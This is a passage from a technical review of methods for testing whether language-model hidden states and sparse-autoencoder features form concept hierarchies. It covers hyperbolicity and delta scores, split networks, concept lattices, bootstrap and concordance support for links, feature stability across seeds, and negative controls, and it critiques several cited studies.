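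A low delta score can mislead too. Any points on a straight line have a score of 0, because a line is a tree without side branches. Hot, warm, cool and cold would probably score close to 0 for this reason, even though "hot" isn't a parent of "warm".

### Hidden states of language models

The largest set of measurements on models comes from Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*. They ran ten open-weight language models on 2,748 prompts covering mathematics, code, common sense and truthfulness. For each prompt and layer, they treated the activation vectors of the prompt's tokens as leaves, sampled 2,000 sets of four, and computed hyperbolicity from straight-line distances. This produced 818,904 measurements. The medians for Qwen2.5-7B-Base show the pattern they emphasise:

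| Prompts | Input embeddings | Middle layers | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.860 | 0.996 | 0.549 |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.905 | 0.995 | 0.676 |
| WinoGrande | 0.895 | 0.995 | 0.648 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.310 | 0.996 | 0.604 |

They conclude that middle layers are far from treelike and that final layers become more so. But none of these medians is possible under the formula they print, the undoubled one above.

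To see why, let *p* and *q* be the two distances that make up *s*₃, with *p* at least as long as *q*. A detour between the ends of *p* through either of the other two points is at least as long as *p*. Together, the two detours use the four distances in *s*₁ and *s*₂, so *s*₁ + *s*₂ is at least 2*p*, and *s*₂ is at least *p*. The gap *s*₃ − *s*₂ therefore can't exceed *q*, and hyperbolicity can't exceed 0.5 for any distances that obey the triangle inequality.

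Hyperbolicity has a lower maximum for straight-line distances. Ptolemy's inequality, which holds for any four points in ordinary space of any dimension, implies that *s*₂ is at least √(2*pq*). If *p* and *q* both equal the largest distance *D*, the gap is at most (2 − √2)*D*, and smaller values of *p* or *q* only reduce it. The maximum hyperbolicity is therefore 0.293. Four months on a circle reach this maximum because they form a square. Doubling the score would raise the maximum to 0.586, which is far below 0.996 and below most of the final-layer values.

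Yang and colleagues describe their estimator only as a sampled four-point estimate and don't say whether they average the 2,000 values or take the largest. Neither choice would explain the discrepancy, since the limit applies to every set of four. The numbers must come from some other calculation, and until we know which one, they aren't evidence that any layer is or isn't treelike.

Some of the comparisons may still reflect a real difference in the models' activations. The score was lower in the final layer than in the middle layers for every combination of model and dataset. On 50 coding prompts, it was always lower for the coding version of Qwen2.5-7B than for the base version. On code that the models wrote themselves, the difference stayed in the same direction when Yang and colleagues switched to cosine distance or centred the vectors. Training on code evidently changed these distances,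 but it may not have changed how well they fit a tree. The leaves are also tokens within one prompt, so even a correct score would describe how a model represents a passage of text, not how it organises concepts such as bird and owl.

### Protein models and a family tree of chatbots

Chourasia, Ali and Patterson (2025), in *Uncovering Hierarchical Structure in LLM Embeddings with δ-Hyperbolicity, Ultrametricity, and Neighbor Joining*, scored the vectors that four protein language models assign to protein sequences. They conclude that ProtT5 is the most treelike on all three of their datasets and SeqVec one of the least. However, they did not divide the half-gaps in their tables by any distance, so a model with shorter vectors gets a better score.

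Their own results make it possible to correct for this. They also report a "neighbor-joining score", which is the average size of neighbor joining's *Q* values, each multiplied by *n* − 2. The triangle inequality makes every *Q* negative or zero, and adding up the multiplied values over all pairs shows that their average size is exactly *n* times the mean distance. The score therefore contains no information about trees, but dividing it by the number of sequences gives the mean distance for each model:

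| Protein model | Half-gap, DNA-binding data | Divided by mean distance | Half-gap, lung cancer data | Divided by mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtT5 | 0.042 | 0.024 | 0.101 | 0.040 |
| TAPE | 0.418 | 0.037 | 0.594 | 0.050 |
| SeqVec | 1.623 | 0.041 | 0.590 | 0.019 |
| ESM-2 | 0.873 | 0.176 | 1.090 | 0.036 |

On the DNA-binding data, SeqVec's half-gap is 39 times ProtT5's before the correction and 1.7 times after it. The order reverses on the lung cancer data, where SeqVec scores best, and on the breast cancer data.

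Even the corrected figures are doubtful, because the printed algorithm subtracts in the wrong order. If the code does the same, its average over random orderings is (*s*₃ − *s*₁)/6, which includes the length of the tree's inner branch. The exact distances for robin, penguin, salmon and seahorse would then score 0.33 instead of 0, and a longer inner branch would make the score worse. Chourasia and colleagues' results on artificial data are consistent with such an error. They obtained 0.32 for points on a sphere, 0.31 for a dense random graph and 0.29 for points in a hyperbolic disc, which should have been much more treelike.

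Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, treated whole language models as the leaves of a tree. They gave 32 models from six families the same 10,000 prompts, turned each answer into a vector, and measured the distance between two models as the average distance between their answers to each prompt. The mean misfit was 0.015 of the largest distance, and the maximum was between 0.12 and 0.16. They interpreted this as a nearly treelike geometry with local exceptions.

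The small mean is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-2 is an outlier. Its average distance from the other models is about 88.5, while the closest pair is 6.8 apart. GPT-2 increases the largest distance, which is the divisor for every set of four, including the seven eighths that don't contain it. If removing GPT-2 halved the largest distance and left the average gap unchanged, the score would double to 0.03. Averaging over thousands of prompts may also even out the distances between models, which would make them more like distances on a star-shaped tree. A delta score would avoid both problems and could be computed from the existing table of distances.

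The maximum says more about how well a tree could fit. By the argument of Erdős and colleagues, if the largest half-gap is *δ*, every tree must get at least one distance wrong by *δ*/2 or more. In the other direction, Houedry and colleagues cite a theorem of Gromov's that guarantees a tree whose errors are all at most

2*δ* log₂(*n* − 2)

For 32 leaves this is 9.8*δ*. If Qiao and colleagues' misfit is the half-gap, then even in the best tree at least one distance is off by at least 6% to 8% of the largest distance. The upper limit on this error is greater than the largest distance, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee here.

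Fitting a tree and measuring its errors is more informative than either limit. Houedry and colleagues designed DeltaZero for this purpose. It gradually adjusts the distances to lower their hyperbolicity while keeping them close to the originals, then converts the result into a tree. They estimate hyperbolicity from small random batches, because checking all sets of four among *n* points takes time proportional to *n*⁴. They warn that batches can miss a few badly fitting points in a large tree, so a researcher should still check the errors on the full table.

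### Delta scores from languages and music

Nobody appears to have published a delta score for a concept hierarchy from a language model. The closest comparisons are with languages and other parts of culture, where researchers also use trees without being sure that they fit. Murawaki collected scores for several language groups and calculated the one for Japonic. Passmore, Wood and colleagues measured musical styles in *Global musical diversity is largely independent of linguistic and genetic histories* (2024). Valério, Tamburini and Corazza compared lists of names for the nights of the month in *Computational analysis reveals historical trajectory of East Polynesian lunar calendars* (2026).

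| Data | Mean delta score |
|---|---|
| Indo-European languages, vocabulary | 0.21–0.22 |
| Germanic languages | 0.23 |
| Ainu dialects | 0.25 |
| 48 East Polynesian lunar calendars | 0.25 |
| Five separate aspects of musical style, in three regions | 0.25–0.35 |
| Japonic languages and dialects | 0.35 |
| All musical features combined, in three regions | 0.36–0.40 |
| 81 Austronesian languages, vocabulary | 0.38 |
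| 38 Polynesian languages, vocabulary | 0.41 |
| 81 Austronesian languages, structural features | 0.44 |

These values are useful only as a rough scale. Valério and colleagues note that there is no accepted statistical test for delta scores, as does Murawaki. Testing is difficult because the sets of four overlap heavily. A hundred concepts give 3.9 million sets but only 4,950 distances, so treating the sets as independent would make almost any difference look significant. Valério and colleagues describe their calendars as substantially more treelike than Indo-European languages, but their score of 0.254 is slightly higher than the 0.21 to 0.23 that the other two papers report.

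The music results depend heavily on the choice of data. In every region, the combined measure fits a tree worse than any single aspect of style, such as rhythm or ornamentation. This may be partly because a single aspect is close to one-dimensional, and points on a line fit a tree perfectly.

Murawaki's simulations show that a low score doesn't require a history of branching. He simulated dialects that never split and only exchanged words with their neighbours. Dialects on a square grid scored 0.43, but those around a single centre scored 0.28, and two weakly connected groups scored 0.15, lower than any real language group in the table. The only simulation in which one dialect was copied from another, the closest to a real split, scored 0.33. This matters less for concepts, since "owl" isn't supposed to have descended from "bird". But a low score could still come from a few clusters rather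 than a taxonomy.

The score can also be computed for each leaf by averaging over the sets of four that contain it. In the calendar data, these scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.32, and the highest was for a list that the researchers had reconstructed from late dictionary entries. For concepts, the same method would find the few that don't fit, such as CLIP's "pool" feature, with little computation.

### Split networks

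Some data fail to fit a tree because two real classifications cross. Robins and penguins are birds, while bats and seals are mammals, but robins and bats fly, while penguins and seals swim. Suppose the difference in kind adds 2 to a distance, the difference in movement adds 1, and each animal has an outer branch of length 1:

| Pairing | Distances | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| robin–penguin, bat–seal (kind) | 3 + 3 | 6 |
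| robin–bat, penguin–seal (movement) | 4 + 4 | 8 |
| robin–seal, penguin–bat | 5 + 5 | 10 |

A tree can include only one of the two splits. Neighbor joining would produce the split by kind, and the tree would not show that movement matters.

A split network includes both. Each set of four appears as a box with an outer branch at every corner, and the sides of the box have lengths (*s*₃ − *s*₁)/2 and (*s*₃ − *s*₂)/2. In this example the lengths are 2 and 1, the contributions of kind and movement. If the data fit a tree, the second length is zero and the box collapses into a single inner branch. The delta score is the short side divided by the long one.

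The delta score in this example is 0.5, the same as the average for random vectors. Hyperbolicity is 0.2 here but close to zero for random vectors in high dimensions, so it separates the two cases. Low hyperbolicity with a delta score near 0.5 therefore suggests a star, while high values of both suggest a real conflict. If the order of the sums stays the same when the distances are measured again on different sentences, that is further evidence of a real second classification, since noise would change the order.

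NeighborNet is the usual method for building such networks with many leaves. It joins leaves step by step, much as neighbor joining does, but can keep conflicting splits. It suits circular data particularly well. For example, if we measure distances between months along the circle, six splits that each divide the year in half reproduce every distance exactly. Any two of those splits conflict, so a tree could keep only one.

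The position of the boxes can show where a tree fails. In the calendar network of Valério and colleagues, most boxes connect lists from the same island or archipelago, where people probably influenced one another. Larger conflicts appear around Tahiti, which had sustained contact with its neighbours from the late 18th century. The main branches remain visible despite both kinds of conflict. A network of concepts might similarly show a clear division between animals and tools, with boxes only among the animals.

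Trees can also misplace leaves that lie between groups. In one of Murawaki's simulations, a dialect between two groups appeared in the tree as an early offshoot of one of them, while the network placed it on the side nearest the other group. In another, two dialects were equally far from both centres, but the tree put them in different groups with stable support, although the data gave no reason to separate them. A concept such as "bat" could end up at the edge of the mammals for the same reason, with no indication that it is also close to birds.

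Split networks have no root, so they don't show which concept is the parent. They are also much more flexible than trees. A tree with 100 leaves has at most 197 branches, but NeighborNet can use up to 4,950 splits, as many as there are pairwise distances. It will therefore draw boxes for noise as well as for real conflicts, so small boxes need confirmation from separate data.

### Several parents and concept lattices

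Allowing a concept to have several parents, as WordNet does, keeps the parent-to-child direction that split networks lose. For example, "penguin" can sit below both "bird" and "swimmer". Inferring such a graph from distances is much harder than inferring a tree. Murawaki describes a compromise from biology and linguistics, in which researchers first infer a tree and then add links for influences between its branches. For concepts, this would mean a main taxonomy with a limited number of second parents, each added only if it improves the fit enough to justify the link.

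A concept lattice is a more systematic version of the same idea. It comes from formal concept analysis, which starts from a table of objects and attributes. A formal concept pairs a set of objects with all the attributes they share, provided no other object has all of those attributes. With bird, mammal, flies and swims as attributes, the four animals produce ten formal concepts. Four pair a single attribute with the animals that have it, such as "bird" with robin and penguin. Four contain one animal and its two attributes. The last two are the set of all four animals, which share no attribute, and the empty set, paired with all four attributes. Penguin lies below both "bird" and "swims", so the lattice can include features that conflict on a tree.

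*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) proposes that language models represent each attribute as a direction and a threshold in their activations. In this account, an object has the attribute if its vector lies past the threshold along that direction, and a concept is the region where several such conditions hold.

Xiong proves that any such set of directions and thresholds produces a lattice. Every table of zeros and ones does, even a random one, so only the lattice's contents can be evidence about the model. Xiong tested this on WordNet terms for animals, plants, food, events and cognition, using Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. GPT-4o chose the attributes, such as "can fly", and labelled which terms had them. For each attribute, Xiong then found the direction that best separated the terms that had it from those that didn't.

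The first test was whether these directions recovered GPT-4o's labels. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, reached 83.2% for animals and plants and ranged from 69.7% to 75.4% for events and cognition. Random directions scored 45% to 50%. The second test was whether the attributes recovered WordNet's ordering of general and specific terms. Xiong scored one concept as included in another if it was strong on the attributes that the other emphasised. F1 reached 77.1% for animals, compared with 66.7% for a baseline that used average vectors and 47.3% for a random one. The method beat the average-vector baseline in 14 of 15 combinations of model and subject. The exception was Mistral on plants, where the method scored 57.1% and the baseline 60.5%.

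These results show that attributes carry information about hierarchy, but not that a lattice describes the models better than a tree. Xiong didn't fit a tree for comparison, and a good tree might recover most of WordNet's ordering too. Some of the examples also don't behave as a lattice should. The combination of "horse" and "zebra" should contain only things that are both, but the top ten results include pony, stallion and foal, which are kinds of horse and not zebras.

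A more decisive test would use terms that have two parents in WordNet, neither of which is above the other. A tree has to drop one parent, while a lattice can keep both. If the model's attributes placed most of these terms below both parents, and rarely placed other terms below a randomly chosen second parent, that would be good evidence for the lattice.

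## Measuring support for individual branches

A tree can fit the data reasonably well overall and still contain branches supported by very little evidence. Biologists therefore calculate a support value for each branch. The most common is bootstrap support, which Felsenstein introduced in 1985 by adapting a general statistical method developed by Bradley Efron.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap imitates collecting the data again. Ecker, Huchon and colleagues (2024), in *A machine-learning-based alternative to phylogenetic bootstrap*, describe how it works for an alignment, a table of DNA with a row for each species and a column for each site:

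1. Draw columns at random until the new table is as wide as the original. Put each column back before the next draw, so that some columns appear several times and others not at all.
2. Build a tree from the new table with the same method as before.
3. Repeat both steps, typically 100 to 1,000 times.
4. For each split in the original tree, calculate the share of the new trees that contain it.

A split that depends on a handful of columns gets low support, because many of the new tables lack some of them.

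To bootstrap a concept hierarchy, a researcher can resample inputs in place of DNA sites, recompute the distances or activation coverage, and rebuild the hierarchy with the same thresholds and pruning rules. Nobody appears to have published bootstrap support for the links of an SAE hierarchy.

Transitive reduction complicates the count. If bird no longer covers owl in one replicate, animal may become owl's direct parent. A count of direct links would then record one loss and one gain, even though owl is still below animal. Counting ancestors avoids this because animal is an ancestor of owl whether or not the link is direct.

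The bootstrap also assumes that the samples are independent. Tokens from one document are not, so the researcher should draw whole documents.

### Support for one parent-child link

Suppose an owl feature fires on 1,000 tokens, 100 in each of ten documents. In nine documents, the bird feature is active on all of these tokens. The tenth is about a football club nicknamed the Owls, and the bird feature is active on only 20 of the 100 tokens where the owl feature fires. Overall coverage is 0.92, so the link passes a threshold of 0.9.

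If we resample tokens, the link passes in about 99% of replicates. If we resample the ten documents, the result depends on how often we draw the football article:

| Times drawn | Share of replicates | Coverage | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 1.00 | kept |
| 1 | 39% | 0.92 | kept |
| 2 | 19% | 0.84 | lost |
| 3 or more | 7% | 0.76 or less | lost |

The support is therefore 74%. It falls to about 67% if we resample the whole corpus, because the number of owl documents then varies too. With only 100 replicates, the 74% estimate would have a standard error of about four percentage points.

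This doesn't mean that the link has a 74% chance of being correct. Efron showed that bootstrap support only approximates the confidence that the data justify. The error depends on the boundary between datasets that produce the branch and datasets that don't. To measure it, we construct a dataset that lies exactly on the boundary, resample that, and record how often the branch appears. If the boundary is flat, the share is one half. In its simplest form, the correction is

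corrected support = Φ(Φ⁻¹(support) − 2Φ⁻¹(boundary share))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the example, we reach the boundary by raising the football article's chance in each draw from 10% to 12.5%, which makes the expected coverage exactly 0.9. The link still passes in 64% of replicates, so the corrected support is only 47%. Ten documents are too few for the formula to be accurate, but it correctly shows that 74% was too generous.

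Ecker and colleagues note that no common phylogenetic program includes this correction, because the second round of resampling requires many more trees. The correction would take much less computation for a coverage link, which needs no tree search.

### Large groups and conflicting data

Ordinary bootstrap support understates the stability of large groups. Suppose a split separates 30 birds from 170 other concepts, and every replicate puts one concept on the wrong side. No replicate contains the exact split, so its support is zero, even though the group is almost intact in all of them.

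The transfer bootstrap, which Frédéric Lemoine and colleagues introduced in 2018, gives credit for near misses. For each replicate, it finds the smallest number of leaves that would have to change sides to turn the original split into one that the new tree contains. If the smaller side of the split has *p* leaves, then

transfer support = 1 − average number of moves ÷ (*p* − 1)

For the birds, transfer support is 1 − 1/29, or 97%. For a group of two, it equals ordinary support. Recording which concepts move would also identify ambiguous ones, such as bat. But high transfer support for the birds is weak evidence that any one concept belongs in the group.

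Both kinds of support tend to approach 100% as the amount of data grows, even if much of the data conflicts with the branch. Suppose 36% of the informative traits favour one pairing of four leaves and 32% favour each of the other two. With 10,000 such traits, almost every replicate would favour the first pairing.

Concordance factors measure the disagreement directly. The gene concordance factor is the share of genes whose own trees contain the branch, leaving out genes that lack the species needed to test it. The site concordance factor is the share of informative DNA sites that support the branch, averaged over sets of four species around it. In this example, the site concordance factor would be 36%, barely above the one third that a star tree with equal branches would give.

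For concept hierarchies, documents or types of text could take the place of genes. In nine of the ten owl documents, bird covers owl, so the concordance factor is 90%. With 1,000 documents in the same proportions, bootstrap support would rise above 99%, while the concordance factor would stay at 90%. Reading the documents in which bird does not cover owl might reveal that the owl feature also responds to football.

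### High support for a wrong branch

Resampling can't reveal an error that would persist with more data of the same kind. In the quartet where parsimony wrongly pairs kakapo with wobbegong, 1,000 traits would give the wrong pairing a bootstrap support of nearly 100%. The concordance factor would also be misleading, because 62% of the informative traits agree with the wrong pairing and only 23% with the true one.

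Real data can show the same problem. Barbosa, Mermudes and Russo (2024), in *Performance of tree-building methods using a morphological dataset*, built trees of insects and their relatives from 115 anatomical traits and compared them with a well-supported tree based on 1,478 genes. Under parsimony with equal weights, average support was 78.8% for splits that agreed with the gene tree and 78.2% for splits that contradicted it. In three of five versions of parsimony that give less weight to conflicting traits, the contradicting splits had slightly higher support than the agreeing ones. Support was more informative under likelihood. With the model that allowed traits to change at different rates, it averaged 96% for agreeing splits and 84% for contradicting ones. These averages exclude splits with support below 50% and come from a single dataset.

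Concept hierarchies have their own systematic errors. The political feature that Cao and colleagues found below a time feature had complete coverage, so resampling the same inputs would return that false link every time. Full absorption has the opposite effect, because if the bird feature never fires on owls, the true link from bird to owl will be missing from every replicate.

Ecker and colleagues tried to make support values match probabilities, so that branches with 70% support would be correct 70% of the time. They simulated 6,000 DNA alignments on known trees and trained a classifier on 70% of the alignments to predict whether an inferred branch was correct from properties such as its length. On the remaining alignments, the classifier's scores were closer to true probabilities than the usual support values were. A similar classifier for concept links would need simulated features with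 the same kinds of errors as real ones.

### What to vary

Documents are only one source of uncertainty. Retraining the SAE or changing its settings can alter the hierarchy even when the documents stay the same:

| What changes | What stays fixed | What a difference in the links reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Documents used to compute the links | Model and SAE | Sampling error in the links |
| SAE seed | Model, training text and settings | The SAE's random starting point |
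| Text used to train the SAE | Model, seed and settings | Sampling error in the features |
| Dictionary size or number of active features | Model and training text | The researcher's choice of settings |
| Layer | Model, text and settings | The layer, where the difference may be real |

Reporting support separately for documents, seeds and layers is better than averaging it. A link could have 95% support across documents and 40% across seeds, which would suggest that collecting more documents won't help. Disagreement between layers isn't necessarily an error, because a model may organise its concepts differently as it processes an input.

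Seeds also share biases. If the training method encourages absorption, twenty SAEs may all lose the same link.

### Matching features between runs

Feature 4,012 in an SAE from one run has no particular relation to feature 4,012 in an SAE from another, so a researcher has to decide which features correspond before comparing links.

The usual approach compares feature directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, pair the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize total cosine similarity. They do this once with encoder vectors and once with decoder vectors, which the features add to the reconstruction. They count a feature as shared if both pairings give it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

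Two features can point in nearly the same direction and still fire on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether paired features from sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds have similar effects on the output of the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed each feature in a pair separately and compared the effects. A pair passed if the two effects differed by no more than half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size.

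Li also derives how much two features' contributions differ at the layer itself, as a share of the first feature's squared contribution:

difference = 1 + *r*² − 2*rcρ*

Here *c* is the cosine similarity of the decoder vectors, *ρ* is the cosine similarity of the two features' activations across inputs, and *r* is the ratio of their overall strengths. If *r* is 1 and *c* is 0.95, the difference is below Li's limit of 0.25 only if *ρ* is at least 0.92. Predictions based on this limit were wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first test images, so comparing activations on shared inputs adds useful information when matching features.

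Matching by direction worked better in a small language model. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a median correlation of 0.90 between the activations of matched features in Pythia-70M. The median for the second-best match was no higher than 0.03.

It is probably safest to run both SAEs on the same inputs and match features by which inputs they fire on. If one owl feature fires on 100 inputs, another on 110, and both on 90, then at least one fires on 120, and their overlap is 90 ÷ 120, or 0.75. Comparing the links on different inputs then prevents the same coincidence from producing both the match and the link. If one run has a single bird feature and another has separate features for songbirds and waterfowl, the right match for the bird feature may be the union of those two.

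Using fixed concepts avoids part of the problem. With labelled pictures, a researcher can find the features that best identify owls and birds in each run, then check whether the owl feature lies below the bird feature. Trees whose leaves are named concepts need no matching, so they are easy to compare across seeds, layers and models.

Suppose a researcher trains 20 more SAEs and finds a match for owl in 18 of them, for bird in 19, and for both in 17. If 12 of those 17 link owl to bird, the link's support is 12/20, or 60%, across all runs and 12/17, or 71%, across the runs that have both features. Reporting both figures lets readers tell how much of the missing support is due to missing features and how much to missing links.

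### Comparing whole trees

The Robinson-Foulds distance is the number of splits that appear in only one of two trees. Barbosa and colleagues divide it by the total number of splits in both trees, leaving out those that separate one leaf from the rest. The result ranges from 0 for identical trees to 1 for trees that share none of the remaining splits.

*Algorithms for Computing the Triplet and Quartet Distances for Binary and General Trees* (Sand, Holt and colleagues, 2013) defines the quartet distance as the number of sets of four leaves that two trees arrange differently. The version for rooted trees uses sets of three. Quartet distance is less sensitive to small changes than Robinson-Foulds distance. For example, if 20 concepts branch off one at a time and we move one concept from one end of the chain to the other, no split survives, so the normalised Robinson-Foulds distance is 1. But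 only the 969 sets that include the moved concept change, out of 4,845, so the normalised quartet distance is 0.2.

A quartet distance is meaningful only relative to a baseline, the distance expected between unrelated trees. According to Sand and colleagues, two random trees differ on average on a share of four-leaf sets that approaches 2/3 as the number of leaves grows, so a distance of 0.6 would be close to chance. Flat hierarchies have a lower baseline, because two trees agree on a four-leaf set if neither divides it into two pairs. For two unrelated hierarchies with 15 groups of 15 concepts each, the expected distance is about 0.50. Shuffling the leaf names on one tree and recomputing the distance gives the right baseline for any two trees.

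Sand and colleagues also describe a version that gives less weight to sets that only one of the trees groups. This makes sense if a junction with many branches represents uncertainty. In a concept hierarchy, such a junction may be a real flat group, which would be a reason to give these sets full weight. Graphs in which features have several parents need a different measure, such as the share of ancestor-descendant pairs that two graphs have in common.

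### Do the features recur?

The evidence on features is extensive, though studies use different definitions of recurrence:

| Study | Model | Features in SAE | Active per token | Requirement | Features that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | – | Match in one other run, by encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | – | Same | 30% |
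| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 64 | Match in two other runs, by decoder | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 256 | Same | 3% |

The most thorough study is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), in which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds and calculated how often each feature reappeared. This rate is close to bootstrap support for a single feature, and it averaged about 75%. Around 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although automatic descriptions of those features could still score well.

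Unstable features often seem to be different ways of dividing the same region of the activation space. Few reappeared individually, but together they occupied much the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 almost always reappeared. A parent in a hierarchy might therefore recur while its children divide the same inputs differently each time.

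More training data reduces the unstable share, but in GPT-2 it levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of matching features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, even though reconstruction was already close to that of the SAE trained on 500 million. They prove that two runs will converge on the same features if, among other conditions, training reaches the best solution and that solution is unique, but good reconstruction doesn't guarantee either of these.

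Stability also depends on the SAE's settings. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between seeds in larger dictionaries, which could make the most specific levels of a hierarchy the least reproducible. Allowing more active features per token also reduces stability. In GPT-2, the stable share fell from 62% with 32 active features to 50% with 80. But allowing more active features might also reduce absorption, since the parent features that Zhang, Lin and colleagues studied in Gemma fired much more reliably with 160 than with 40. A setting that makes links pass the coverage test may therefore produce features that don't recur. The drop to 3% in Pythia-70M is a special case, because only 21% of features in the SAE with 256 active per token fired often enough to analyse.

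SAEs that penalise activity were more stable in GPT-2. When about 62 features were active, 81% of their features were stable. However, they explained 83% of the variance, while a TopK SAE with 64 active features explained 89%.

Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict feature stability from a single run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, a classifier using six simple statistics ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how closely a feature's vector resembled those of its ten nearest neighbours. Features in crowded regions were more stable, contrary to the team's expectation. A researcher could use such a classifier to flag links whose parent or child is unlikely to reappear in another run.

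### Do the links recur?

A link can recur only if both of its features do. If parents and children were as stable as the average GPT-2 feature and independent of each other, both would have a match in about 56% of runs. Parents may be more stable than average, because stable features fired more than twice as often as unstable ones. But both features can recur without the link. In an artificial test in *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the feature forest of Luo and colleagues recovered 23 of 24 features but found the correct parent for only two of the eight features with exactly one parent.

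The closest measurement across seeds is in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026), which studied attribution graphs rather than hierarchies. The links in these graphs represent how strongly each feature at one layer of Pythia-70M affects each feature at the next. Matching features one to one between seeds recovered 22% of a graph, measured by squared link strength. Representing each feature as a combination of several features from the other seed recovered 57%. Comparing single features may therefore make a hierarchy look less reproducible than it is.

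The TopK cut also had a large effect. For the features active in one seed's SAE, combinations recovered 85% of the graph when Li used all of the other SAE's features, but only 47% when Li used just that SAE's active features. Adding back the tenth of inactive features closest to the cut closed 73% of the gap. Coverage graphs also ignore features just below the cut, so their links may vary between seeds for the same reason.

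Shen and colleagues tested parent-child links directly, but on new activations instead of new seeds. Their AG-SAE learns features and links together and allows several parents. They froze the features and links of each method, then checked whether the links still held on unseen data from Gemma-2-2B. A language model separately judged whether the links made sense. For features with one parent, the results were:

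| Method | Links that held on new data | Links judged meaningful |
|---|---|---|
| AG-SAE | 99.8% | 76.9% |
| Feature forest | 92.9% | 56.9% |
| Ordinary SAE, links added afterwards | 71.5% | 69.1% |
| Matryoshka SAE, links added afterwards | 60.4% | 30.4% |
| Tree SAE | 24.6% | 23.3% |

The first column favors AG-SAE because it selects links by similar criteria during training. The gap between the columns is more informative, because it shows that at least 36% of the feature forest's links held on new data without being judged meaningful. Stability across inputs is therefore weak evidence that a link is correct.

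No published study appears to have counted how many parent-child links recur across SAE seeds. Grandien and colleagues report stable graph sizes, but this doesn't show whether the same links recur. They could check by using the images they already have to match features between their three runs. Very few links should recur by chance. If every feature in their TopK graph for CLIP had a match, and the 3,011 links ran at random from the 225 parents to the 2,120 features, two runs would share about 19 links.

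## Made-up hierarchies and known trees as controls

A link can recur in every run because the method would produce it from any data. Researchers can detect this with controls, which are cases where they already know whether a hierarchy exists. A negative control contains no hierarchy, so a method that finds one there can't be trusted. A positive control contains a known hierarchy, which the method should recover.

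### A claim about right angles

The main dispute over negative controls concerns word vectors. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied the output vectors of Gemma 2B, which the model compares with its final activation to choose the next word. They define a concept's vector by the effect of adding it to that activation. For example, adding the animal vector should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between one animal word and another.

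It follows that all animal words have the same dot product with the animal vector, *b*ₐ, and that all other words have a dot product of zero if the origin is chosen suitably. The same holds for mammals and the mammal vector, with a value *b*ₘ. Subtracting the animal vector from the mammal vector gives:

| Word | Dot product with (mammal − animal) |
|---|---|
| dog | *b*ₘ − *b*ₐ |
| robin | −*b*ₐ |
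| hammer | 0 |

Adding this difference vector only shifts probability between mammals and other animals. Adding the animal vector must not change the odds between the two, so Park and colleagues conclude that the two vectors are perpendicular. In general, the difference between a child's vector and its parent's should be perpendicular to the parent's vector.

"The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models" tests whether a parent category's vector is orthogonal to the difference between the child's vector and the parent's. It uses 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, and estimates each category's vector from its words. The cosine similarity between the parent vector and the difference was close to zero throughout the hierarchy when the word vectors were whitened first, but not when they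 weren't.

### Bleggs and rubes

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha and colleagues (2025) call such results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". They found a similar pattern for emotion words, for categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each, and for a matrix of random, untrained output vectors.

They explain it with a vocabulary of six tokens, *a* to *f*, in a space of six dimensions. Whitening makes the six vectors perpendicular, and we can give each a length of 1. Now invent a hierarchy. Tokens *a*, *b* and *c* are "bleggs" and the rest are "rubes". Among the bleggs, *a* is a "lant", *b* is a "nant" and *c* is a "blip". On the scale that Park and colleagues use, a category's vector is the average of its tokens, so blegg is (*a* + *b* + *c*)/3 and lant is *a*. Then

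blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The made-up child passes the test exactly, but the result depends on the scale. Golechha and colleagues write blegg as the plain sum *a* + *b* + *c*, which would give 1 − 3 = −2.

Gemma 2B represents about 256,000 tokens as vectors in 2,048 dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular, but random vectors in that many dimensions nearly are. If two random vectors of length 1 have *n* coordinates, each coordinate adds a product with mean 0 and variance 1/*n*² to their dot product. The dot product then has variance 1/*n* and standard deviation 1/√*n*, or 0.022 for Gemma. Golechha and colleagues argue that a made-up hierarchy should therefore pass the test with errors of about this size, so passing it is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

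### What the baselines rule out

Replying to critics, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines. In its main text, the first version of the paper tested the WordNet hierarchy without random parents or shuffled vectors. A later version added both.

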